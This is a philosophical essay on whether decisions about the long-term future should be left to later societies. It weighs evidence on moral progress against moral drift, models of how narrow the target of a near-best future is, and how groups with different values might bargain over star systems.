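Christiano's claim about altruism seems the weakest part of his argument. His evidence is about what people typically want for the distant future, but he expects influence to go to the people who care about it most, and they may not be typical. A thousand people who mildly hope that humanity will flourish could have less influence than one person who devotes his life to spreading a creed. It also matters what the creed is. Christiano says that a nationalist who wants his own people to flourish has a slightly distorted version of Christiano's own values, but that description doesn't fit a nationalist who wants to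 exterminate other peoples.

Christiano's estimate of a factor of ten depends on a large assumption, that the bargaining succeeds. Fanatics might refuse to bargain. Society might have to hit a narrow target, but that isn't in itself a reason for despair. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet people have built many aircraft.

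Crawford's last objection applies even if people with Christiano's values have all the influence. They might fail to give their AI systems the values they intended, succeed but later realise that those values were mistaken, or get into a war with aliens. Crawford infers that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good, and he is probably right. But to decide whether to leave ethical questions to future society, we need to compare that with the alternatives. A small group that decided everything now could also lose control of its AI systems or pick the wrong values, and it would have had less time to notice its mistakes. The risk that fanatics might take control of future society is different, because it gives people who would decide wisely today a reason not to leave decisions to that society.

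### Great on its own terms

In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, the AI alignment researcher Nate Soares (2022) argues that the world probably won't coordinate well enough to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, so a small group may have to take drastic action. That group may end up with the power to shape the whole future, whether or not anyone wants it to. Critics ask whether so few people should have so much control. Soares agrees that they shouldn't directly decide how the future goes. He thinks they should make the world safe and then hand that decision back to some healthy process that allows for moral growth.

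Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to lock in their morality 2,000 years ago. Most people today would consider this a tragedy, and he thinks locking in the morality of any modern society would be equally tragic. In his view, the people in charge should first end the immediate danger, which would remove the pressure to hurry. Humanity could then spend as long as it needed on research and debate before committing to anything permanent. He doesn't favour delay for its own sake, and thinks the process might be quick if AI systems did much of the thinking.

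Soares is fairly optimistic that people who got this far would choose a good process, because science has a good record on difficult problems and most people would prefer to leave room for moral growth if they thought about it. He also thinks that anyone competent enough to align a powerful AI system is more likely to be willing to give up the power it brings. This last reason is doubtful. People who are skilled at controlling AI systems may not want to share that control, and the researchers who worry about having too much influence over the future may not be the people who decide how to use the systems.

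Soares says that the future should be "great on its own terms", and one reader asked what this could mean. A future has no terms of its own, because it can't care about anything. If the phrase means that future people would approve of their world, the standard is too weak, because, as Carlsmith pointed out, brainwashing can produce approval. If it means that the future would be great by our standards, then our values still shape the goal.

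Another reader defended Soares by returning to the Romans, arguing that the present is good by its own standards rather than Roman ones because the Romans had no way to lock in their values. The idea is only that the people who control a powerful AI system shouldn't favour their current values over other people's, or over the values humanity would develop if its moral understanding improved.

The critic replied that no procedure for letting values develop is neutral. People's moral views agree in familiar situations, where nobody has to say which view is right, but diverge in unfamiliar ones. Their agreement in the familiar situations doesn't determine which view to follow in the others. Anyone who picks a procedure for developing values further therefore relies on her own values to judge which procedures are good. The critic thought this was fine as long as people admit it.

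Some realists would say the critic gives up too easily. Richard Boyd held that "good" refers to a cluster of natural properties, roughly as "tiger" does. People have learned more about tigers by studying them, and if Boyd was right, they could learn about goodness by similar methods. Choosing a process of moral inquiry would then involve no more favouritism than choosing a method in zoology. But a group that had to choose a process before anyone had settled whether Boyd was right would still be relying on its own judgment.

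Soares's argument doesn't require complete neutrality, however, because some choices impose their makers' values on the future more than others do. A constitution that protects free speech and allows amendments reflects its authors' values, as does one that establishes a state religion forever, but only the first leaves citizens free to argue that its authors were wrong and then change it. The group that Soares imagines would have to set some rules, such as who takes part, whether anyone may leave, and what people may do to persuade each other, but it could leave those rules open to revision too.

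## Whether later moral views are better moral views

Letting later generations revise rules helps only if those generations tend to improve them. The same is true of the law that expires after thirty years and leaves insect farming to a future legislature. Moral views will almost certainly change by then, but the legislators who wrote the law need some reason to expect moral progress, meaning change for the better, rather than moral drift.

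Suppose today's legislators have a 60 percent chance of being right about the insect farms. If opinion changes because people examine evidence and arguments, their successors will have a 75 percent chance. If opinion drifts for other reasons, their successors will have a 50 percent chance. Leaving the decision to them then improves the odds only if the chance of reasoned change is above 40 percent. These figures are invented, but a legislator could estimate the chance of reasoned change without knowing whether insects matter, though she would need to know how societies change their minds.

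### Later selves and later societies

In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky answers a common objection to his advice to make decisions that will look good after moral progress. The objection is that future people will condemn us just as we condemn people in the past, but that these changes in moral views are only random. On this view, we call the acceptance of homosexuality progress because we judge the past by today's standards.

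Moral realists told Karnofsky that they cared about what is objectively right, not about what anyone will think later. Others told him that morality was just the arbitrary standards of one's own time, so there was nothing to improve. Karnofsky doesn't believe morality is objective, but he cares what he would think of his choices after more reflection and learning, just as someone can believe that taste in art is subjective and still want to develop better taste. He counts a change as "progress" only if his reader would endorse it because it brings people closer to an objective truth, results from better reasoning, or is an improvement for some other good reason.

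One reader worried that Karnofsky was confusing his future self with a wiser self, when he might instead have fallen victim to propaganda or spent years rationalising what he wanted to believe. The reader thought this unlikely and was happy for people to defer to their later selves in most cases, but saw no such reason to defer to later societies.

A change in one person's moral views seems different from a change in a society's. Someone who changes her mind about meat can often remember what she used to think and why she stopped thinking it. She can also choose what to read and be suspicious of a conclusion that suits her. This kind of learning makes the reflection principle plausible. But a society's opinions can change without anybody changing their mind or hearing a new argument. Suppose 60 percent of people approve of insect farming, couples who approve have three children each, couples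 who disapprove have two, and all the children keep their parents' views. Approval will rise to 69 percent in a generation.

The reader sketched a model of how moral ideas might spread. An idea can catch on because it sounds good, because it helps people solve practical problems such as surviving the winter, because it makes them happier, or because it leads them to have more children. In poor farming villages, ideas that sounded good but led to hunger wouldn't last long. Such ideas can last in rich societies, which can absorb the harm. The shift from poverty to wealth could have produced some excellent changes, including the acceptance of homosexuality, and could produce terrible ones next. The reader admitted making up the model on the spot, so it isn't evidence of what really happened. But it does show that a list of good changes isn't enough to justify trusting whatever caused them, because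 the same cause may have bad effects in new circumstances.

Karnofsky replied that he was asking only what someone would think after doing the sorts of things he expects to lead to progress. The reader accepted this, and would also defer to a society that reached its conclusions by trustworthy methods, but thought it was wide open whether ordinary history is such a method. Karnofsky's reply defends his own advice but doesn't help the legislators, who would be leaving the decision about the farms to whoever holds office in thirty years, however those people formed their opinions.

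### Why every generation sees progress

The reader argued that history would appear to contain a great deal of moral progress even if moral views had changed completely at random, so the appearance of progress doesn't show that later views are better.

Imagine a society with an answer to each of a large number of yes-or-no moral questions. In every generation, each answer has a 10 percent chance of flipping for no reason at all. The chance that an answer from k generations ago matches today's is (1 + 0.8ᵏ)/2, which gives the following figures:

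| Generations ago | Answers that match today's |
|---|---|
| 20 | 51% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0 | 100% |

A historian who assumes that today's answers are correct will see twenty generations of moral progress, most of it recent. People ten generations from now will see the same pattern leading up to their own time, and will think that we got about 55 percent of the answers right. People at the start of the period would see the same changes as decline. Another of Karnofsky's readers guessed that almost anyone from more than 500 years ago would admire our technology but think we live in an age of moral decay.

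None of this shows that moral views have changed at random. The past would seem to get steadily better as it approached the present whether the changes were random or all improvements, so we can't use that impression to tell which happened.

Random change would also tend to harm a society that is already right about most moral questions. If it is right about 70 questions out of 100 and changes one answer at random, it has a 70 percent chance of replacing a right answer with a wrong one. So legislators who think highly of their society's morals have more reason to worry about random change than legislators who think it gets most things wrong.

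### Past wrongs and present ones

Many people who hope for wiser successors start from the thought that their own society is probably doing something terrible. The philosopher Evan Williams gives two arguments for this view in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society are responsible, as with slavery.

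His inductive argument is that nearly every other society has been guilty of such wrongs, and that many of the people involved sincerely thought they were behaving well. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, but they prided themselves on being civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had given up human sacrifice. They were right that this was progress but had no idea how much was left to do, and we are in the same position. Our parents' generation clearly didn't get everything right, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first to do so.

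Williams's other argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It might be mistaken about which creatures matter, what harms them, how to punish criminals, how much to help poor foreigners, or what it owes to future generations. On some of these questions, a mistake in either direction would be catastrophic. If abortion is as bad as killing an adult, the United States has permitted about a million killings a year. If it is harmless, a culture that pressures women into continuing unwanted pregnancies has disrupted a great many lives for nothing. Someone who is 95 percent sure that her society is innocent on each of fifteen independent questions should be only 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent, sure that it is innocent on all of them. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 25 percent, if no two of the errors could occur together, to 95 percent, if they always occurred together.

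The inductive argument judges past societies by present values, but it holds whether or not those values are right, so it avoids the trap described above. If our condemnation of those societies is broadly correct, then societies commonly do great wrong without noticing, and if it isn't, then we are badly mistaken about morality ourselves. Either way, we have little reason for confidence. A commenter on a blog post that shares the title *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* objected that people in a hundred years may well condemn the society of 2025, but that theirs won't be the one true point of view either. This is a fair reply to Williams, who is writing for other moral realists, but an anti-realist can still worry that she would be horrified by her society's practices if she thought about them properly.

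Present moral views probably contain serious mistakes, but it doesn't follow that later views will contain fewer. Suppose every society has ten important practices and gets three of them badly wrong, though not always the same three. Each generation could correctly infer from past wrongs that it was also doing something terrible, yet later generations would do no better. The record of past wrongs alone therefore gives us as much reason to distrust our successors' views as our own.

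Williams doesn't take improvement for granted. He says that to end an unknown catastrophe, a society must discover what it is doing wrong and then be able to stop. Discovery requires a marketplace of ideas in which good ideas beat bad ones and spread to everyone involved in making decisions, and he fears we don't have one. Large numbers of voters and legislators reject evolution and human-caused climate change despite near-consensus among scientists, and he expects that moral discoveries would be no more widely accepted, even if moral experts came to agree on some. He thinks it would be worth making sacrifices on the scale of a war to speed up intellectual progress, but admits that such extreme measures might be among the things later generations have to undo.

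Williams also wants societies to be rich and flexible enough to change course. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery if the states had ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong. He recommends laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. This is sensible, but expiring laws make it as easy for the next generation to abandon something its parents got right as to correct their mistakes.

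### The spread of liberal values

To infer from errors in present moral views that later views will be better, we need evidence about what causes moral views to change. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that the main cause is moral truth.

Huemer points to a long shift towards liberalism, by which he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence. Every country has outlawed slavery. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. In 1804 the sitting vice president of the United States killed a former Treasury secretary in a duel over some insulting remarks, which would be unthinkable today. Opinion has also become more liberal on torture, war, votes for women, segregation and empire. Huemer sees in these changes a single coherent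 outlook that has been gaining acceptance for centuries, almost everywhere. If moral views changed at random, we would expect changes on different issues to be mostly unrelated.

He thinks human beings recognise moral truths by reason, as they recognise truths of mathematics, and not because something like the injustice of slavery acts directly on their brains. This ability is weak, and emotion, upbringing and evolved instincts usually overwhelm it. A few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice one or two of their society's errors. John Locke, for example, defended tolerance for people of other religions but thought that nobody should tolerate atheists. Such reformers tend to argue better than their opponents, and they are more likely to be writers, professors or politicians. Once they have won, the next reformers can start from where they stopped. A society could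 move from horrific values to decent ones in this way over several centuries, without anyone seeing very far ahead.

This is a plausible story, but much of it would work equally well if the reformers were wrong. A professor's opinions spread partly because she is a professor. To show how much people once admired war, Huemer quotes Nietzsche, Henry Adams and Zola, who were the sort of influential writers his account relies on. Many professors and social reformers also supported eugenics in the early twentieth century. Huemer's account requires influential people to be less biased about morality than everyone else, and they may only be better at defending their biases.

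*Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) mentions other explanations of the trend: socialisation, the growing similarity of economies and technologies, lessons from history, pressure to be consistent, and the usefulness of shared norms to societies that have to cooperate across the globe. Nathan Cofnas attributes the trend to self-interest. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, thinks this explanation has a gap. It is at least incomplete, because if part of what makes a moral rule right is that it serves everyone's interests in the long run, people who pursue their interests may end up with the right rules.

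Huemer replies that these rival explanations leave too much to coincidence. Industrial economies may have had less use for slaves, he argues, but that wouldn't explain why women won the vote and torture lost its appeal at around the same time. This is a good objection, but a few broad causes could answer it, since wealth, trade and literacy might each have affected dozens of issues at once.

Philosophers usually discuss these explanations as a test of moral realism. For someone deciding whether to trust future society, it matters more which of them involve responding to reasons. People respond to reasons when they learn from history or notice that their principles conflict, whether or not moral facts exist. They generally don't when they adopt the values of their trading partners. The legislators could therefore remain neutral about realism, but they would have to judge which causes were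 mainly responsible for the change in moral views.

### Whether slavery had to end

Almost everyone uses the abolition of slavery as their example of moral progress. On Huemer's account, abolition was likely to happen eventually because moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, slavery is unjust, and people tend to abolish what they come to see as unjust.

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was much more of an accident. Slavery had existed for thousands of years in many parts of the world, with little organised opposition. The campaign that ended it in the British Empire grew out of the work of a small number of Quakers, at a time when slavery was still very profitable. In the 1830s the British government agreed to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 percent of its annual spending. MacAskill draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown,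 who thinks the British movement might easily never have happened.

Huemer could answer that every country eventually abolished slavery, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. But this is much weaker evidence than a count of countries suggests, because the countries didn't decide independently. Britain used its navy and diplomats to press other countries to give up the slave trade, and colonial powers imposed their laws on much of the world. Suppose fifty countries each had an even chance of abolishing slavery for reasons unrelated to its being wrong. If they decided separately, the chance that all fifty would abolish it is less than one in a quadrillion. If one country decided and the others followed, the chance is one in two. The actual chance must be somewhere in between.

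Even if abolition was an accident, the abolitionists had excellent reasons, and nobody today should be less sure that slavery is wrong. But the accident would weaken the hope that good reasons eventually win without much luck. If a society might have kept slavery for another two centuries despite the slaves' own resistance, we can't rely on it to notice the harm it does to insects.

### The narrowing circle

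Huemer struggles to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberal values. Gwern's *The Narrowing Circle* describes an acquaintance who, when asked, similarly struggled to think of ways moral concern might have shrunk. The essay disputes the popular idea that people's moral concern expanded from their families to their nations to humanity, and will extend to animals next.

Gwern argues that this history leaves out everything people have stopped caring about. The ancient Greeks took their gods' wishes seriously. When a messenger reported that he had met Pan on the road and that Pan felt neglected, his city's legislature listened respectfully and made amends. Families once fed their dead and tended their graves, while later generations dug up Egyptian mummies and ground them into paint. Medieval courts tried rats and sometimes acquitted them, while factory farms give pigs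 no such consideration. Prisoners have not obviously gained from the move from floggings to long sentences. The US Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008. Some northern European countries used little judicial torture before the Romans arrived, a lot under Roman rule, little again afterwards, and then more when centralising states revived Roman law.

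People usually don't notice when the moral circle narrows because they approve of the change. An atheist, for example, doesn't think of the god Pan as having lost his rights. So historians of the expanding circle count each expansion as progress but leave out each contraction because they see it as correcting a mistake. The resulting record almost inevitably shows progress.

Gwern's examples aren't equally strong. If Pan doesn't exist, nobody wronged him by closing his temple. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* points out that people can extend moral concern too far, to things with no welfare or interests, so withdrawing it may be an improvement. It adds that much moral change has concerned how much beings count rather than whether they do. Women, for example, usually had some moral standing, and people have sometimes treated the destruction of enemies or swarms of insects as good in itself.

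The treatment of prisoners and pigs is harder to explain away. If it has become worse, that is a decline by the liberal values whose spread Huemer describes, and no change in factual beliefs excuses it, since nobody has discovered that prisoners or pigs don't suffer.

Gwern also suspects that some apparent moral improvements are superficial. The United States hasn't executed anyone for treason in decades, perhaps because it has become more merciful, or perhaps because it is now so secure that no traitor could do it much harm, whereas Benedict Arnold could have handed the British a fort that controlled New York. Americans condemned waterboarding as torture when other countries used it, and then their own government used it on suspected terrorists. If people hold a moral view only while it is easy to hold, they may abandon it when circumstances get harder.

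### What surveys can measure

Historical examples are easy to cherry-pick. Surveys that repeat the same questions over time partly avoid this problem. American opinion has shifted a lot on gay rights since the 1970s and hardly at all on abortion. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of argument available to each side. Almost everyone thinks harm and fairness matter, while appeals to authority, loyalty or purity persuade mainly conservatives. A position with better harm and fairness arguments than its rival should therefore gain support among both liberals and conservatives, and gain it faster the bigger its advantage.

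To test this, the researchers asked people recruited online which kinds of argument support which positions, and compared the answers with 44 years of results from the General Social Survey, an American poll. The predictions were highly accurate. Further studies in the United States, Britain, Brazil and Israel found that liberals and conservatives largely agree on which arguments support which positions, so the measure doesn't just record what people already believe.

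Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested the psychological part of the theory by giving 375 people moral arguments for positions on nine issues. Arguments from care and fairness could sway people across the political spectrum, while arguments from authority, loyalty and purity could sway conservatives. This supports the idea that arguments cause some of the change, though an experiment like this can't establish how much of the shift over several decades they caused.

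These results are encouraging for anyone who feared that moral opinion changes at random, but a position can gain support through harm arguments whether or not it is correct. Suppose 60 percent of liberals and 20 percent of conservatives hold a position supported by harm arguments, while arguments from authority support the opposing position. If 2 percent of the people who are open to an argument against their view switch sides each year, 84 percent of the liberals and 45 percent of the conservatives will hold the position after 44 years. It would spread just as quickly if its harm arguments rested on false statistics, or if authority and loyalty mattered more than most liberals think.

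Someone who believes that morality is mainly about harm and fairness has more reason to be pleased with this process, since it favours arguments based on harm and fairness, though such arguments can still be bad. The process also depends on free discussion. Strimling told Nautilus, in *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective*, that it can't work unless people are discussing the issue.

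American polls are also weak evidence about the rest of the world. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved further apart, especially those concerning tolerance and self-expression, on which rich Western countries had pulled away from the others. Neighbouring countries had become more alike. This counts against the idea that the whole world is now converging on liberalism, although forty years is a short time by Huemer's standards, and a gap can widen while every country moves in the same direction at a different speed. Nor is the divergence evidence that moral views are getting worse. Western countries may have improved faster than the rest or drifted further from the truth, and we would need a moral standard, not just surveys, to tell which.

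The divergence also complicates any plan to leave decisions to future society. Christiano hoped that most people's long-run preferences would be broadly altruistic. If values continue to diverge, the outcome may depend heavily on which countries have the most power when the decision comes up.

### Signs of improvement

People without a complete ethical theory can still look at how a moral view changed. An improvement is easiest to recognise when it corrects a factual error. Courts stopped executing witches largely because people stopped believing in witchcraft. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that this was an advance in knowledge, not morality, since nobody calls a man humane for putting away his mousetraps when he thinks there are no mice. Lewis is right that the judges deserve no moral credit for the change, but for someone choosing a decision procedure, it is enough that the courts now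 make better decisions.

*Science-informed normativity* (2022) suggests that most moral progress comes from better scientific understanding of the world, for example in debates about God, free will or consciousness. It also accepts that people who start with very similar values may end up with very different views after the same discovery. If biologists found that insects feel pain but forget it a second later, one legislator might want to ban insect farming anyway and another might stop worrying about it. Both views would be better informed, but we still wouldn't know which was right.

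Some of the relevant facts also take a long time to emerge. *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress* raises the possibility that in an unjust society that gives poor single mothers little support, it might be better all things considered to keep the norm condemning unmarried women who have children, even though abandoning it may seem clearly progressive. People who abandoned the norm would find this out only after living with the results.

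Removing an inconsistency is a weaker sign that moral views have improved. If two moral beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, but a society can easily give up the wrong one. In a future where all babies develop in artificial wombs, people might see no important difference between a late foetus and a newborn. They might conclude that killing either is wrong. Or they might conclude that killing either is acceptable, and raise several babies for three months, keep the one with the nicest temperament and painlessly kill the others. Both societies would be consistent, so most people today, who would find the second appalling, would have to rely on that judgment to prefer the first.

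Hearing from people whom earlier generations ignored is a more promising way for moral views to improve. Slaves knew things about slavery that their owners didn't, and had no motive to overlook them. When a debate gains witnesses and loses none, its participants have more evidence, and we don't need a complete ethical theory to see that judges usually do better when they hear both sides. But participants can still disregard a witness, and some victims, such as insects, can't testify at all. People who claim to speak for them may be wrong about what insects need.

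Legislators can also make these signs more likely. Suppose they think there is only a 35 percent chance that opinion about insects will respond to reasons over the next thirty years. On the earlier figures, their successors would then have a 59 percent chance of being right, slightly below the current legislators' 60 percent. If the same law paid for research on insect pain, required the farms to admit independent inspectors, and obliged the next legislature to hold public hearings before it voted, the chance that opinion will respond to reasons might rise to 50 percent. Their successors would then have a 62.5 percent chance of being right, and it would make sense to leave the decision to them.

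## Whether future society would get close to the best outcome

Even if those successors decide better than today's legislators would, they could still create a world worth only a small fraction of what they could have created. If the default is worth 1 and the best feasible future is worth 100, a society that achieves 10 is a huge improvement but still falls 90 short. That shortfall is a reason to put someone else in charge only if someone else would get closer.

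*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) illustrates how much value the future could lack even if humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and that if it survives, the future will on average be 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would add 0.2 × 10, or 2 percent of the best future's value. Leaving those risks alone but making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 90, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. If the chance of survival were 95 percent and the average future 5 percent as good as the best, the ratio would be 361. With 99 and 1 percent, it would be 9,801.

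These numbers are illustrations, although MacAskill says the first pair is close to his own views. They measure only how much there is to gain. He isn't sure how much anyone can do to improve the futures in which humanity survives, and he thinks this is the strongest argument against prioritizing that work.

### A narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the same series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that few of the futures humanity might reach by accident are close to the best. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "near-best" future has at least 90 percent of that future's value, and a "mostly-great" one has at least half. They measure value by gambles, so a future is less than half as good as the best one if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better.

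By this measure, it isn't obvious that good futures fall far short of the best one. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and do as they like without harming others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Most people would surely prefer a guarantee of this to a coin toss between extinction and something even better. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), they say their own intuitions favour the guarantee even over a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction, but they think these intuitions are mistaken.

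One of their arguments is that a single error could ruin an otherwise wonderful world. Its inhabitants might own digital minds as property, which would be a catastrophe if those minds matter as much as people do. Or they might give digital minds the vote and soon be outnumbered, which would be just as bad if human values have some special importance. They might fill the world with blissful beings who have no knowledge or friendships. That could be ideal if experience is all that matters, but nearly worthless otherwise. It's possible that nobody in these worlds would be unhappy or notice that anything was wrong.

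MacAskill and Moorhouse model the value of the future as a product of factors. With five independent factors, each equally likely to have any score between 0 and 1, the average score is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three quarters of these futures are worth less than 0.034, while the best one in a thousand is worth at least 0.48. These low values result largely from multiplying the scores. If value were the average of the five scores, a typical future would be half as good as a perfect one.

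The model also assumes that the factors are independent, which might not be true under a good decision procedure. If the same wise institutions settled all five questions, the scores would tend to rise and fall together. In the extreme case where all five scores are always equal, the average value of the future is 1/6, about five times as high as when they are independent, although no factor has a higher average score. So it may be more useful to improve how society makes decisions in general than to correct its views on one question.

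Carl Shulman, commenting on the summary, objected that if the future is this fragile, improving it is less worthwhile than it looks, because whatever anyone fixes, society will get something else wrong and still lose nearly everything. He thinks there is more to gain from preventing disasters, such as a permanent dictatorship, in worlds where society would tend to get things right. MacAskill replied that this depends on how many factors are multiplied together to give the future's value. If five factors each score 0.5, perfecting one raises the value from about 3 percent to 6 percent of the maximum. With a hundred such factors, perfecting one also doubles the value but leaves it practically zero.

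### Value that levels off and value that grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse also base an argument on how value depends on resources. On some views, such as total utilitarianism, doubling resources can double value, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views a perfect society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. A society that settled every galaxy within reach but put each to its second-best use would achieve only 10 percent if the best use produced ten times as much value.

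Getting close to the best outcome seems easier if value levels off as the number of good lives grows. Suppose x star systems full of good lives are worth x/(x + 1). One system then achieves half of the maximum value and nine achieve 90 percent, so what happens to the rest of the universe hardly matters.

However, many views of this kind are demanding too. If value levels off in the universe as a whole, and the universe is full of alien civilisations, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, so twice as many resources still do about twice as much good. If we instead count only the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how we count bad things. Suppose humanity settles 10²² star systems and all but one are good. If the values of good and bad things level off separately, by the formula above, the good systems are worth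 almost 1 and the bad one subtracts a half, so a single bad system removes about half of the future's value.

We could instead subtract the bad systems from the good ones and then apply the formula, which makes the future worth almost 1. This view is easy to satisfy but has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of good lives cancel out a million galaxies of bad ones, adding one good star system raises the value of the future from 0, the same as extinction, to a half. One reader proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off, which avoids the problem. MacAskill thought this was neat, but said near-term extinction would then probably look very attractive, because the worst futures would be so much worse than the best ones are good.

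MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that only a narrow and rather implausible set of views makes it easy to achieve most of the possible value. They eliminate one formula after another, which leaves room for a reply like DeGrazia's. Someone might be more confident that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as possible than that any of these objections to value levelling off is decisive.

People who are unsure which view is right can average over the views, but the result depends on how value on one view is scaled against value on another. In one of the essay's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future on a view without limits and 0.8 on each of two views with an upper limit. With equal credence in all three, the average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia is mostly great. But that average treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on every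 view. If the gap counts for ten times as much on the view without limits, the average falls to 0.13. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it should count for more on that view, though they don't claim to know how much more.

### Why present agreement proves little

A narrow target is less worrying if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether people would eventually agree about what to aim at. This agreement would have to be widespread, accurate and motivating, so that most people with power had the right moral view and acted on it. They would have to want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who devotes her life to fighting poverty doesn't have this motive if she wouldn't change course after learning that something else mattered more. If nearly everyone would develop this motive under good conditions, even a global dictator might well create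 a great future.

Almost everyone agrees that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but people with very different values can all want them because they are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both support a cure for malaria. Once everybody is rich and healthy, they will have to decide how to use their health and wealth. The life with the most pleasure might be a state of constant bliss in which a person hardly wants anything, and that might be a poor life according to the view that only satisfied preferences matter.

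People also have reasons to go along with their neighbours. In the nineteenth century the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy, and the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation that it should, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Such agreement might not last once the pressure has gone. People also haven't thought about ethics for very long, and their views could move further apart as they think more. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they walk, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

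Advanced AI could correct many factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, which would resolve some moral disagreements. But politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose their AI advisers the same way. People may also reject good advice. For example, someone might suspect that after years of reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, and still buy their partner a birthday present.

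Another hope is that people will become more generous as they get richer, because there is only so much they can usefully spend on themselves. The evidence for this is weak so far. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, while their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. People might also keep wanting more for themselves, such as galaxies to collect, even when they have everything else.

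Forethought's main argument is that people are unlikely to agree whether or not there are moral facts. If moral facts exist, the correct view may seem so alien that people won't act on it even if they learn what it is. If they don't, nothing would lead people with different starting points to the same detailed view. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. This is a strong argument against expecting complete agreement. A small disagreement could lose most of the value if value can grow without limit, but rough agreement might be enough if value levels off.

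### A deal that works and one that doesn't

People who never agree can still trade. Suppose two groups share 100 star systems, of which 10 are near Earth. The Homebodies want human communities in the near systems and don't care about the others. The Expanders want as many happy people as possible and don't mind where they live. Each group starts with 5 near systems and 45 far ones, so it has half of what it wants. If the Expanders swap their 5 near systems for the Homebodies' 45 far ones, the Homebodies get everything they want and the Expanders get 90 percent.

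If we replace the Homebodies with Worshippers, who want as many shrines to their god as possible and also don't mind where they are, no division can give both groups more than half. A system full of shrines has no room for happy people, so whatever one group gains from a new division, the other loses.

The two groups might do better if a system could serve both purposes. Suppose happy pilgrims living among shrines would give each group 70 percent as much value as having the system to itself. Both groups should then prefer to share all 100 systems, but if the figure were only 40 percent, they should divide them. Forethought points out that similar values can be the hardest to reconcile. For example, two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

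| Situation | The other group gets | The Expanders get |
|---|---|---|
| Homebodies, equal shares, no trade | 50% | 50% |
| Homebodies, equal shares, after trading | 100% | 90% |
| Worshippers, equal shares | 50% | 50% |
| Worshippers, sharing every system at 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Homebodies, Expanders start with a tenth, after trading | 100% | up to 90% |
| Worshippers, Expanders start with a tenth | 90% | 10% |

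The last two rows show why trade could matter so much to a minority. With 1 near system and 9 far ones, the Expanders could offer their near system for all 81 of the Homebodies' far ones. The Homebodies might hold out for better terms, since the Expanders would gain even if they got only two far systems in return. But when the other group is the Worshippers and there are no pilgrims, the Expanders can't get more than the tenth they started with.

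So if value keeps growing on the correct view, that view's supporters need a large share of resources from the beginning. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand is an altruist, they will make up about one in a hundred of the people whose desires grow with their resources. Those altruists would also have to hold the correct view.

### Threats, concentrated power and early lock-in

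Trade also fails if people use their resources to make threats. Suppose the Homebodies have their 10 near systems, and a ruthless group threatens to fill one far system with suffering animals unless the Homebodies hand over half of what they own. If the Homebodies think one such system is as bad as 10 good ones are good, they lose half their value by giving in and all of it by refusing. The threat uses only 1 percent of all the resources. People with good values may also be less willing to threaten anyone, so they could lose most of their resources to people who make threats. Forethought thinks that without such threats, trade would make the future mostly great on all the views it considers except those on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources.

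If only a few people have power, perhaps none of them will have the right values. Suppose one person in a thousand has them. A random group of ten people then has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, while a random group of ten thousand almost certainly includes one. And the people who end up with total power probably won't be a random sample. Democracy can block trade as well. If most voters are Homebodies who find distant settlements unnatural, they might ban such settlements even though they would lose nothing by allowing them.

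Early lock-in is dangerous because people may make permanent decisions before anyone knows what is worth trading for. If whoever reaches a star system first owns it forever, fast and greedy settlers could soon take most star systems. But waiting can also make bargaining harder. While people are fairly poor, they mostly want things like food, safety and comfort, which a small share of the universe could supply. Once they have those, their remaining wants may keep growing with their resources, as the Worshippers' desire for shrines does.

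### Whether the shortfall justifies taking control

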